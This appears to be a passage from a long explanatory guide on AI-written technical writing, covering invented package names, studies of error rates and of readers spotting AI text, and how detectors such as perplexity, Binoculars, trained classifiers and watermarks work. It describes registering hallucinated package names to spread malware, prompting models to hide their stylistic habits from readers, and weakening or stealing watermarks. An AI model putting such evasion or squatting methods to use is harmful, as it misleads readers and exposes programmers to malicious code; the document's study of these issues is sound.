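Asking for variety in a prompt doesn't give the model first-hand details to write about. Suppose an engineer has moved a large database to a new server. The copy took nine hours instead of the expected two, a log file filled the disk, and an old report stopped working the following Monday. A model can turn her notes on these problems into a useful article. But if she asks only for "an article about moving a database", the model has no information about them and will probably recommend making a backup and testing the new server, which is good advice that the reader could find elsewhere.

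There are traces of this difference in the comparison of Stack Overflow answers. ChatGPT's answers had 26% fewer words about perception than the human answers, and 35% fewer about seeing in particular. Kabir and colleagues take this as a sign that people included more of their own observations. Five of the 12 programmers in their study said tricks and insights known only to experienced people helped them tell the human and ChatGPT answers apart. These signs are less useful when an author gives the model real notes or the model invents an experience.

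When an editor finds a draft too general and asks the model for more specific examples, the model can only stay vague or make something up unless it is given facts or can look them up. Kalai and colleagues cite related theoretical work, which finds that for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training text will either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that keeps to familiar material will be more generic and may also be more accurate.

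### How fabricated details arise

Some errors would occur even if a model's training text contained no mistakes. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing two tasks: writing a true statement and judging whether a given statement is true. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random, plausible errors. The model serves as the judge, and counts a statement as valid if the probability it assigns to that statement is above a certain threshold. A model that often fails this test must be giving substantial probability to false statements, so it will also write some of them. The relationship is:

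error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V* ÷ *E* − δ

Here *V* is the number of valid statements, *E* is the number of plausible errors, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text at that threshold. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining. *V* ÷ *E* is also tiny for birthdays, because each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones. A model that did no better than chance on someone's birthday would misjudge about half the statements, so nearly every date it gave would be wrong.

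A model can learn spelling from patterns, but a birthday is an arbitrary fact that the model has to have seen, preferably several times. The share of facts that appear only once in a collection is a standard estimate of how much the collection leaves out. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Post-training can teach a model to abstain instead, but the usual tests give developers little reason to do that.

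Technical writing is full of arbitrary facts. Thousands of pages give the default port of a popular database, but the release that added a minor option may appear in only one changelog. Option and function names follow conventions, so a model can easily produce a name that looks right, and readers who know the conventions may find it even more convincing.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, measured one kind of fabricated detail, invented package names, on a large scale. Packages are bundles of reusable code that programmers install by name from public registries, so a computer can check whether a name is registered. The researchers gave 16 models popular questions from Stack Overflow and programming tasks that another model had written from the descriptions of popular packages. The models produced 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript.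 The researchers collected package names from installation commands in the answers, and also asked each model which packages its code and the original task would need. They counted any name missing from the registries' lists as invented.

Models invented 440,445 of the 2.23 million package names, or 19.7%. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. Models that named a wider range of packages also tended to invent more, which fits the trade-off between range and accuracy.

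The models often repeated their inventions. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same false name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Asking a model the same question again is therefore a poor check, because it may repeat the wrong answer.

When a model invents a package name, an attacker can register that name and put harmful code under it. Willison describes in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* how Bar Lanyado tested this in 2024. Lanyado noticed that models' answers repeatedly included instructions to install "huggingface-cli", which did not exist, so he published a harmless package under that name. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though the count doesn't show how many came from people following a model's instructions.

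### Error rates from 2023 to 2026

In 2023 Kabir and colleagues put 517 Stack Overflow questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted human answers, documentation and other sources, and found incorrect information in 52% of them and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material in 77%. The 52% figure is the best-known error rate for AI answers to programmers, but it is now mainly of historical interest.

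Over half of the incorrect answers misunderstood the question, and about a third contained factual errors, such as a link that didn't exist or a function that couldn't do what ChatGPT claimed. The code usually looked fine. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, while 48% were faulty logic and 39% were wrong or invented functions and libraries. ChatGPT made mistakes in 45% of answers to the most viewed questions and 58% of answers to the least viewed, which is consistent with models having more trouble with facts that rarely appear in their training text.

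The 12 programmers, most of them students, then compared pairs of answers without labels. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of those answers were wrong. The 77% is partly due to the choice of questions, since ChatGPT had answered five of the eight incorrectly. The programmers also failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time, even though they could search the web, read documentation and run the code. Seven of them blamed the thorough, easy-to-read explanations.

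The same programmers correctly picked out ChatGPT's answer about 81% of the time. They were better at telling who wrote an answer than whether it was right. The study had 12 participants with 20 minutes each, so it can't give a reliable rate for programmers in general, but it shows that competent readers can miss mistakes in a well-written answer.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, tested package names again by giving the prompts from the 2024 study to five models released by March 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Churilov checked the names in their 199,840 answers against the live registries. He didn't count names that the registries' rules forbid, or correct references to real packages whose code goes by a different name from the package. The table compares the results with the earlier ones.

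| Models | Invented share of package names |
|---|---|
| Open models, 2024 study (average) | 21.7% |
| Commercial models, 2024 study (average) | 5.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, best in the 2024 study | 3.59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, worst in the 2026 study | 5.02% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, the open model in the 2026 study | 4.80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, best in the 2026 study | 3.63% |

The leading open model now does about as well as the commercial ones, but the best result has hardly changed. The comparison is only approximate because Churilov took package names from the code and installation commands, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages. GPT-5.4-mini ran with minimal reasoning and gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package.

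All five models invented the same 104 package names. Churilov suggests that they learned some from tutorials and posts that call a package by an informal name, and produced others by extending a naming convention too far. For example, programs built with the Ember framework refer to "@ember/service", which looks like a separate package but is part of Ember's main package, so an instruction to install it separately is wrong. Comparing answers from several models wouldn't catch a mistake they all make.

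Smaller models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four programming languages and found that all of them invented packages. A DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, invented 12.6% of its Python packages and 44.8% of its packages for Rust, a less widely used language. Someone producing articles as cheaply as possible might well choose a small model.

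These tests leave out the tools that have changed AI-assisted writing most. Churilov did not let the models search the web or run their code, and notes that looking names up could eliminate this kind of error. A model that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error message and can correct the draft. Kalai and colleagues also cite several studies in which search reduced fabrication. Current models that use these tools make fewer such mistakes than ChatGPT did in 2023.

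The tools have limits. When a search finds nothing useful, the usual scoring still rewards a guess. A package with an invented name may also install successfully because an attacker has registered that name. Of the 2,282 invented names Churilov tracked, people registered 25 within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

A model's answer today is therefore more likely to be correct than one from 2023, especially if the model used tools. But readers can't tell from the prose whether it is correct, because a model can describe a command it made up as clearly and confidently as one it has just run.

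## The signals readers use and how well they work

Few authors say whether a model wrote their text, so readers look for signals, which are features of a text or its source that suggest who wrote it or how good it is. Style signals are features of wording and layout, such as favourite words, repeated sentence patterns and heavy formatting. Substance signals are details a reader can test, such as a version number, a reference, an account of a failure or a piece of code. Provenance signals concern the source and include a real author, an edit history or someone who answers questions about the text.

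The table gives rough estimates of how much effort a reader with some technical skill needs to check each signal, and how much effort it takes to fake the signal. For signs of AI writing, the last column gives the effort needed to hide them.

| Kind | Signal | What it mostly reveals | Cost to check | Cost to fake or hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Words and sentence patterns that models overuse | Authorship | Seconds | One line in a prompt |
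| Style | Leftover chatbot remarks or markup | Authorship | Seconds | A quick proofread |
| Style | Repetition | Usefulness | The time it takes to read the text | A round of editing |
| Substance | A described failure | Usefulness | Minutes to hours, to reproduce it | Nothing, if nobody tries to reproduce it |
| Substance | Exact versions and measurements | Correctness | Minutes for a version, often hours for a measurement | Minutes for a real version, nothing for an invented measurement |
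| Substance | References that exist and support the claim | Correctness | Minutes each | Cents, for a model that can search |
| Substance | Code that runs | Correctness, in part | Minutes on a spare machine | As much as writing working code |
| Provenance | A named author with a track record | Correctness, indirectly | Minutes | Minutes for an invented profile, years for a real record |
| Provenance | An edit history | Authorship | Minutes, if the author shares it | An hour or so of staged edits |
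| Provenance | Somebody who answers questions | Correctness | A message and a wait | Little for routine questions, more for new evidence |

### What Wikipedia's editors look for

Volunteers who clean up AI-generated text on Wikipedia keep a long public list of its stylistic signs, *Signs of AI writing*, with examples from the site's articles, drafts and comments. Many of the signs arise because AI-generated text tends to replace unusual facts with statements that could apply to almost anyone. In the editors' illustration, "inventor of the first train-coupling device" becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry". A company's chief executive becomes someone "associated with leadership" of it, and a gallery that "is" an exhibition space "serves as" one.

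Other signs are leftovers from the chatbot. In October 2026 the most common signs in new AI text on Wikipedia included Markdown (the formatting code that chatbots use, which differs from Wikipedia's), machine-written edit summaries and disclaimers about which sources were available. These are much stronger evidence than a word that chatbots favour, because few people would type them by accident, but they are easy to delete.

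The words on the list change with each generation of models. "Delve", "tapestry" and "intricate" were typical of 2023 and early 2024. By 2025 "delve" had become rare in model output, and "showcasing" and "highlighting" were better clues. For text from mid-2026 onwards, the editors list "dependable", "practical", "quietly" and "steady", along with shorter sentences. A reader who still searches for "delve" will miss most recent AI text. Newer words such as "practical" and "steady" are weak clues in technical writing because they are also ordinary words in manuals.

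These words are even less reliable signals in technical writing, where some of them have ordinary technical meanings. "Underscore" is a suspicious verb in an encyclopedia article, but in a programming tutorial it is usually the character in a variable name. "Key" is a standard database term, and "landscape" is a page orientation. The editors say that one or two such words may be a coincidence, but many together are among the strongest clues. They don't count synonyms of these words.

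Wikipedia's editors ask people not to treat the signs of AI writing as the problem itself. Removing the bold type and the word "pivotal" from an AI-written article doesn't fix a false claim or an invented reference, and it makes both harder for the next editor to find. Wikipedia's rule for quickly deleting AI-generated pages relies only on the most objective signs.

### What word counts can establish

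Researchers can learn more from vocabulary when they have millions of texts to compare. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) examines over 15 million abstracts published between 2010 and 2024. Its method follows studies of excess deaths during the Covid pandemic, which compared actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years.

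The preprint, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024), sets out the steps. For each word, the researchers took the share of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022 and extended the trend to 2024. They then compared this expected share, *q*, with the actual share, *p*, in two ways:

frequency gap = *p* − *q*

frequency ratio = *p* ÷ *q*

The ratio of observed to expected frequency is a better measure for rare words, and the difference between the two is better for common ones. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, which suggests that at least 4.5% of abstracts had been processed with a language model. Counting abstracts that contained any of several marker words raised this minimum to 11.1% with a set of 222 rarer words and 11.0% with a separate set of ten common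 words, including "crucial", "insights" and "within". The published version raised the figure for 2024 to at least 13.5%.

Vocabulary also changes for other reasons. The pandemic brought a surge of new words in 2021, but nearly all of them were tied to subject matter, such as "remdesivir". The surge in 2024 was twice as large and consisted almost entirely of words that suit any subject, two-thirds of them verbs. Miletić and Falk found a similar shift in papers on language technology, where "utilize" and "subsequently" became more common while "use" and "then" became less so.

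Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, turned the minimum into an estimate. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, against an expected 33%. The gap is 17 points, but it misses every abstract that went through a model and would have contained "these" anyway. Even if all model-edited abstracts contained the word, their share of the total, β, would have to be higher:

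β ≥ (0.50 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) = 0.25

The researchers repeated this calculation with sets of marker words so large that nearly every model-edited text should contain at least one. They estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 had help from a model. The 89% includes papers in which a model edited only one section. For 255-word passages, the estimate was 68% in discussion sections and 32% in methods sections. Methods sections are probably the part of a paper most like a technical manual.

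These estimates describe collections of papers and reveal little about any one paper. The word "these", for example, would have appeared in a third of abstracts even without models. The estimates also depend on the assumption that human vocabulary would have followed its old trend, which becomes less safe each year. And they measure use of a model for any purpose, including correcting grammar. If nine papers in ten show traces of a model, readers can't use those traces to tell sound papers from bad ones.

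Readers who distrust these words may also be unfair to people writing in a second language. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates for 2025 range from 28% of papers from the UK to 85% from South Korea. Some of that difference is probably real, since models are more useful to people who struggle with English. But Kobak and colleagues point out that native speakers may use models just as often and be better at noticing and removing words that sound odd.

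### What the other signals add

Substance signals let a reader test a claim without knowing who made it. Jonathan Corbet could reject the pitch about Linux 6.11 without deciding whether a machine had written it, and anybody else could have found the error within minutes.

Some signals of substance are hard to fake without giving readers what they need. A tutorial passes a test run only if its commands work, whether a person or a model wrote them. A reference that exists and supports the claim is equally useful whoever found it. But a measurement such as "the copy took nine hours" is easy to invent, and a reader can check it only by copying a similar database on similar equipment.

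A description of a failure is valuable because it warns the reader about something that looks right but doesn't work. It is weak evidence that a person wrote the text, since a model can invent one on request. The absence of such descriptions is also weak evidence that a model wrote it, because reference manuals written by engineers contain very few of them.

Provenance signals help most when a claim is impractical to test. A reader can't run a database for six months to check a setting, but can see whether the author has maintained such databases for years and has corrected earlier articles. That record supports a new article only if the author checked the article, and Rachel Andrew's team has received drafts that experts hadn't checked. A website's name is even weaker evidence, since a content farm can buy it.

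An edit history can show that someone typed and revised a text over several days, but not where the ideas came from. For this reason, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) assesses prose and ideas separately. It finds that leading models now identify AI prose about as well as specialised detectors.

Asking the author a question may reveal more. Someone who fixed a fault can usually say what the log showed just before the fault, or run another command and post the output. An author who relied on a model can paste in the model's reply, so a fluent answer proves little, and new evidence that the reader can check is more convincing.

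### Can readers tell who wrote a text?

Experiments on this question seem to contradict each other. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people. Participants moved one slider between "certainly machine" and "certainly human", and another between "certainly fake" and "certainly legitimate", so they could rate a story as both machine-written and true. The fragments came from news outlets, misinformation databases and six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 2 13B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. On average, people rated human and machine text almost the same. The average rating for each model fell between 0.44 and 0.55, where 0.5 is undecided.

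Loth and colleagues conclude that people can't tell machine-written text from human text, but their evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If people saw them in that proportion, only around 46 of the 2,318 judgements concerned human text, too few to rule out a modest ability to recognise it. The total also conflicts with their report that each person judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgements.

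In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks…*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) took non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words from eight American publications and had a model write an article to match each title, subtitle and length. In the first round, five freelancers judged 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers never used models, or never used them for writing. They identified 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to guessing. The fifth, who edited model-written text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, and all of them did well. Together, the five frequent users identified 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3% of the human ones.

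The five frequent users then judged 240 more articles, half of them AI-generated. The AI articles came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o with an extra round of paraphrasing, and o1-pro, which was used both with and without instructions to avoid the habits these readers had described. The majority verdict was wrong on only one of all 300 articles. The readers received no training and never learned which articles they had got wrong.

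Experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36% and originality in 24%. They also noticed when quoted experts all talked the same way. One spotted repeated names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles. Readers with little experience looked for the wrong things. They took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI and thought people were more likely than models to write grammatically, yet they still rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average.

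Scientific readers were poor at recognising AI-written abstracts in *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took abstracts of machine-learning papers from before ChatGPT and had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, rewrite each one and also write a new one from the full paper. Thirty-three readers with relevant expertise made 98 guesses about whether an abstract was human, rewritten or fully generated. They got 35 right, while random guessing would get about 33.

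Readers suspected some AI involvement more often in the human abstracts (18 of 32) than in the fully generated ones (13 of 33). One reader described a generated abstract as the work of "a well educated researcher". Others suspected AI in human abstracts because they lacked results or used complicated phrases, and one of these readers had first thought the author wasn't a native English speaker.

*Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (Sadallah, Sheikh Asadi and van der Plas, 2026) tested one reader on 60 introductions to published linguistics papers and 60 that Claude Opus 4.8 had written for the same papers. The introductions averaged about 600 words. The reader, a student from outside the project, had studied a standard account of how introductions establish the subject, point out a gap and present the new study. The student also had a summary of how models'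 introductions tend to differ from people's.

The student got 108 of the 120 right, citing the structure of the argument for 118 of the 120 and style for only 15. People often skip one of the three stages of an introduction or change their order. In the full collection, 28% of the human introductions omitted a stage, while the models nearly always covered all three. None of the 608 machine-written introductions began by presenting the new study. Telling Claude about the three stages made its text easier to recognise. The student caught all 30 introductions written with this guidance and 24 of the 30 written without it.

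| Study | Readers | Text | Model | AI text identified | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loth and colleagues | 1,054 participants, mostly educated Europeans | News fragments | Six models, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | No reliable difference from human text | No reliable difference from AI text |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 people who didn't write with models | Articles under 1,000 words | GPT-4o | 57% | about 52% |
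| Russell and colleagues | 5 frequent users | The same articles | GPT-4o | 93% | 3% |
| Akpinar and colleagues | 33 people with machine-learning expertise | Abstracts, with a target of 150–200 words | Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 56% |
| Sadallah and colleagues | 1 student with guidelines | Introductions of about 600 words | Claude Opus 4.8 | 90% | 10% |

How well the signals work seems to depend mostly on the reader. In the first round of Russell and colleagues' study, both groups judged the same articles from the same model, so the gap between the groups must come from the readers. Having used a chatbot isn't enough, since everyone in Akpinar and colleagues' study had used one. The successful readers had either worked regularly with model-written prose or learned about its specific habits beforehand.

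Length probably matters too, because a 200-word abstract leaves little room for a pattern to repeat, and authors and models follow the same conventions when writing one. But none of these studies tested this by comparing short and long versions of the same texts.

Text from a newer or larger model is not always harder to detect. Llama 3.1 8B fooled experts, while a briefed student caught most of the text from Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model. Prompts made text easier to detect in some cases and harder in others, as the guided introductions show. None of the studies tested the models released in autumn 2026, and readers' skill may not carry over to them.

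Feedback is the least studied of these factors. Russell and colleagues expect it to improve individual readers, but they didn't test it. Loth and colleagues found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, which they attribute to learning and then fatigue. The briefing in Sadallah and colleagues' study worked well, but its summary described the same collection they drew the test from. A reader given general advice about AI writing would probably do worse.

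None of these experiments used tutorials, documentation or bug reports. The closest evidence is the 2023 Stack Overflow study, in which programmers were better at recognising ChatGPT's answers than incorrect ones. Russell and colleagues didn't investigate factual accuracy, because it didn't seem to be an important clue for their readers. Someone can therefore be excellent at recognising AI prose but no better than others at noticing a dangerous command.

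### Why signals wear out

The strength of a signal depends on how much more common it is in one kind of text than in another. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a single number:

likelihood ratio = share of AI-written texts with the signal ÷ share of human-written texts with the signal

To update a guess, a reader multiplies the odds that a text is AI-written by the likelihood ratio. For a verdict of "AI" from one of the frequent users in the first round, the ratio is about 93 ÷ 3.3, or 28. If half the articles are AI-written, the odds rise from 1 to 1 to 28 to 1, a probability of about 97%. For the people with little experience, the ratio is 57 ÷ 52, or 1.1, and the probability rises only from 50% to 52%.

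Single words vary just as much in how well they signal a model's help. If 68% of abstracts had such help and "these" appears in 33% of the rest, it must appear in about 58% of the assisted ones to bring the overall share to 50%. Its likelihood ratio is 58 ÷ 33, or about 1.8, which is too weak to judge any one abstract. "Delves" was a much stronger signal in early 2024. It appeared 28 times as often as the earlier trend predicted, so about 27 in every 28 abstracts containing it were beyond that prediction. But it was rare, so most model-edited abstracts didn't contain it.

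A signal becomes less useful as the two shares move closer together. The figures in the next table are invented and are based on the assumption that half of all tutorials are AI-written.

| Signal | Share of AI-written tutorials | Share of human-written tutorials | Likelihood ratio | Probability that a tutorial with the signal is AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delve", at first | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 95% |
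| "Delve", after people pick up the word | 10% | 5% | 2 | 67% |
| "Delve", after models drop it | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 | 50% |
| A described failure, at first | 2% | 20% | 0.1 | 9% |
| A described failure, after operators ask models for one | 20% | 20% | 1 | 50% |

There is some evidence for each of these changes. Models largely stopped using "delve". Wikipedia's editors cite research suggesting that people's speech and writing are picking up models' habits, though unevenly. Holzwarth and colleagues note that other writers now avoid the marker words, and say it is unclear which effect is stronger. Avoidance would keep the ratio high for a while, because the words would become rare in human text too.

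A sign of human writing can quickly become unreliable. One of Russell and colleagues' frequent users treated contractions, slang and words like "just" as evidence of a human author, and identified 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles as AI-generated. But o1-pro wrote informally, and the same reader identified only 17% of its ordinary articles and none of those it wrote under instructions to hide its habits. The other four readers relied on different clues and were still mostly accurate, so the majority verdict remained accurate too.

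Combining signals helps, but readers shouldn't multiply the ratios as if the signals were independent. Words that models overuse tend to appear together, so once a tutorial contains "showcasing", finding "highlighting" in the next paragraph adds less evidence than it would on its own.

The same calculation works for correctness if we compare correct and incorrect texts instead of AI-written and human-written ones. Working commands are more common in correct tutorials than in incorrect ones, and that will remain true even if models write every tutorial. Code that runs may therefore remain good evidence that the instructions work, even if it stops being evidence that a human wrote them.

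### One fault described twice

Suppose a server's disk stays full after somebody deletes a huge log file. On Linux, deleting a file doesn't free its space while a program still has the file open. This incident and the two passages below are invented.

The generic passage:

> A full disk can significantly affect the performance and reliability of your server. Start by identifying large files and removing logs you no longer need. Then implement log rotation and proactive monitoring to prevent similar issues in the future.

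The grounded passage:

> Our Debian 12 server reached 100% disk usage at 03:10. I deleted a 38 GB nginx access log, but `df` still showed 100%. `lsof +L1` listed the deleted log, because nginx 1.22.1 still had it open. Restarting nginx freed the space. Next time I'd empty the file with `truncate -s 0` instead of deleting it.

The generic passage looks more like AI in style, with "significantly", "proactive monitoring" and a tidy ending about the future. But company help pages were written this way long before ChatGPT, so these features are probably only modest evidence of AI. The grounded passage is plain and in the first person, which would have impressed the reader whom o1-pro fooled.

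The two passages differ more clearly in substance. Everything in the generic passage is true, but a reader who follows it will delete the log, find the disk still full and not know why. The grounded passage describes that failure and explains it. A careful reader can confirm from Debian's package list that version 12 comes with nginx 1.22.1, and from the `lsof` manual that the option finds deleted files that are still open. They could also reproduce the fault on a spare machine in a few minutes by deleting a large file while a program has it open. Nobody can check the time or the size of the log, but the repair doesn't depend on either.

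Neither passage comes with any record of its origin. A reader could ask whoever wrote the grounded one for the `lsof` output, which someone who had dealt with the fault might still have. But a model could also write convincing output, so the reader would do better to run the command on their own server.

The details in the grounded passage are therefore poor evidence that a person wrote it or that any server filled up at 03:10. The explanation is still correct, and restarting nginx would free the space.

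## Software that detects AI-written text

Detectors address only whether a machine wrote a text. Most work from the finished text alone. Some measure how predictable the wording is, and others learn to tell human from AI-written text using a large collection of examples. Watermarking requires the model's developer to hide a pattern in the text as the model writes it, which a second program looks for later. By late 2026, the best commercial detectors made very few mistakes on ordinary prose, but their results on edited and technical text were much less consistent.

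### Perplexity

A language model gives every possible next token a probability before it picks one. A detector can run a model over a finished text and record the probability of each token in it. Machine-written text tends to consist of likely tokens, with fewer improbable ones than human writing.

Perplexity turns these probabilities into one number. For a text of *L* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*<sub>L</sub>:

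log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*<sub>L</sub>) ÷ *L*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities a language model assigns to the tokens in a text. If every token had a probability of one in four, the perplexity would be 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity suggests that a machine wrote the text. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tested three commercial detectors in 2026, the commercial detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much the predictability varies across a text.

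Calculating perplexity takes little computation and requires only a language model, but the result also depends on the subject of the text. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer had a higher perplexity than typical human text, because "capybara" and "astrophysics" rarely occur together and the detector doesn't have the prompt that explains them. A detector can therefore mistake AI text on an unusual subject for human writing. It can also mistake predictable human writing for AI text, since an instruction to save the file and restart the computer has a low perplexity whoever writes it.

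### The Binoculars ratio

Hans and colleagues' detector, Binoculars, corrects for the subject by using two related models. It divides the text's log-perplexity under the first model, M₁, by a "cross-perplexity" that shows how predictable any model's text would be at the same points:

*B* = log-perplexity under M₁ ÷ log-cross-perplexity of M₁ and M₂

To calculate the cross-perplexity, the program looks at every possible next token at each position in the text and averages how improbable those tokens are under M₂, weighting each by its probability under M₁.

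Suppose a text begins "The log filled the", and the two models make these invented predictions:

| Next word | Probability under M₁ | Probability under M₂ |
|---|---|---|
| disk | 50% | 60% |
| drive | 30% | 30% |
| server | 20% | 10% |

The cross-perplexity term at this position is −(0.5 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.2 × ln 0.1), or 1.08. If the next word is "disk", the text's own term is −ln 0.5, or 0.69, and the ratio is 0.64. If the next word is "server", the text's own term is 1.61 and the ratio is 1.49. Binoculars averages each kind of term over the whole text before dividing, and flags a text that scores below about 0.9. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly flagged it.

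Binoculars needs two open models that split text into tokens the same way, but it needs no training examples and no help from the company whose model wrote the text. Using two versions of Falcon, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, Hans and colleagues detected over 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

Text that models have memorised is a problem for this method because every word of it is predictable. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars flagged three of the 11 famous texts in the study. Hans and colleagues point out that a model could easily produce such text, so in that sense the score is right. But people wrote the Constitution, and the method could also wrongly flag a tutorial that quotes a standard licence or a much-copied installation guide.

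### Classifiers trained on pairs

Other detectors learn from labelled examples. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company built an early version of Pangram, now among the most accurate commercial detectors. They started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier. For some of these, they had language models write a "mirror", a new text with closely matching content. They then trained a neural network to distinguish human text from AI text. Because each mirror covers the same subject as its original, the network can't tell them apart by subject alone.

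Most pairs were so easy that the network soon stopped learning from them. Emi and Spero ran the half-trained detector over the larger pool of human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI-written. They had models write mirrors of those documents, added both to the training set and trained the detector again. This focused the training on human writing that looks machine-made, which causes false positives.

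A trained classifier needs a large supply of text known to be written by people, plus new examples of AI text whenever models change. In May 2026 Pangram acknowledged that some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models had been passing as human, and released an update to catch it.

Desai and colleagues showed that a general-purpose chatbot can now detect AI-written text when given only a fixed prompt. In a sample of 860 documents, accuracy on prose rose from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 English documents written by people, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. Each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts in the full collection. One of the researchers works for Pangram.

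Chatbots also explain their verdicts, but the reasons they give aren't always the real ones. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models existed as proof that a human wrote the text. But when Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, no more verdicts changed than when they ran the same prompt twice.

### Watermarks

A watermark provides evidence that ordinary text lacks. Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed a well-known scheme in 2023. Before the model picks each token, a program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, seemingly at random. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green each time and a text of *L* tokens contains *G* green ones, the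 test is:

*z* = (*G* − *L* ÷ 2) ÷ (√*L* ÷ 2)

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones. If a text contains 140, *z* is about 5.7, which would happen by chance less than once in 10 million unmarked texts. The big advantage of this test over other methods is that its false positive rate follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on how anyone writes.

The main weakness of watermarking is that it requires the developer's cooperation. Hans and colleagues note that only someone with full control over a model can watermark its output. Anyone can run an open model without the marking step, so a reader can conclude very little from the absence of a watermark. Geng and Poibeau write that later editing can greatly weaken a watermark. They also mention the risk of "watermark stealing", in which outsiders work out the pattern and could then mark text the model didn't generate.

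A technical page made up mostly of commands also has little room for a watermark. A watermark works by making the model favour certain words when several are acceptable, and a shell command may have only one acceptable form. Changing part of a file path to fit the watermark, for example, would make the path wrong.

### Why one flag in six can be wrong

Every detector that works from the finished text makes some false accusations, and how much they matter depends on what share of the texts are AI-written. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), a study of machine-written websites, gives an example. Suppose 5% of 10,000 texts are AI-written. A detector with perfect sensitivity flags all 500 of them. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also flags 95 of the 9,500 human texts. So 95 of its 595 flags, or about one in six, are wrong.

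The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *s* for the sensitivity and *f* for the false positive rate, is:

share of flags that are wrong = *f*(1 − *b*) ÷ (*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*)

The table applies it to 10,000 texts. The second and third rows use error rates that He and Govindan cite for Binoculars on RAID, a large public benchmark.

| AI-written texts | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
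|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 1% | 500 | 95 | 16% |
| 5% | 73% | 1% | 365 | 95 | 21% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 400 | 475 | 54% |
| 1% | 100% | 1% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 5% | 100% | 0.01% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% |

A detector's operator can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing the score at which it flags a text. On RAID, accepting more false positives raised the sensitivity of Binoculars from 73% to 80%, but more than half the flags would then be wrong. A forum that wants to remove AI-written answers should therefore look first at the false positive rate, because its moderators can't work out from a claim of "99% accuracy" how many innocent people they will accuse.

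### Is there a limit to detection?

In 2023 Sadasivan and colleagues argued that reliable detection would become impossible as models came to write more like people. Their argument uses the total variation distance, TV, between human and machine text. TV is 0 if the two sources produce every possible text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. They proved that no detector can exceed this limit:

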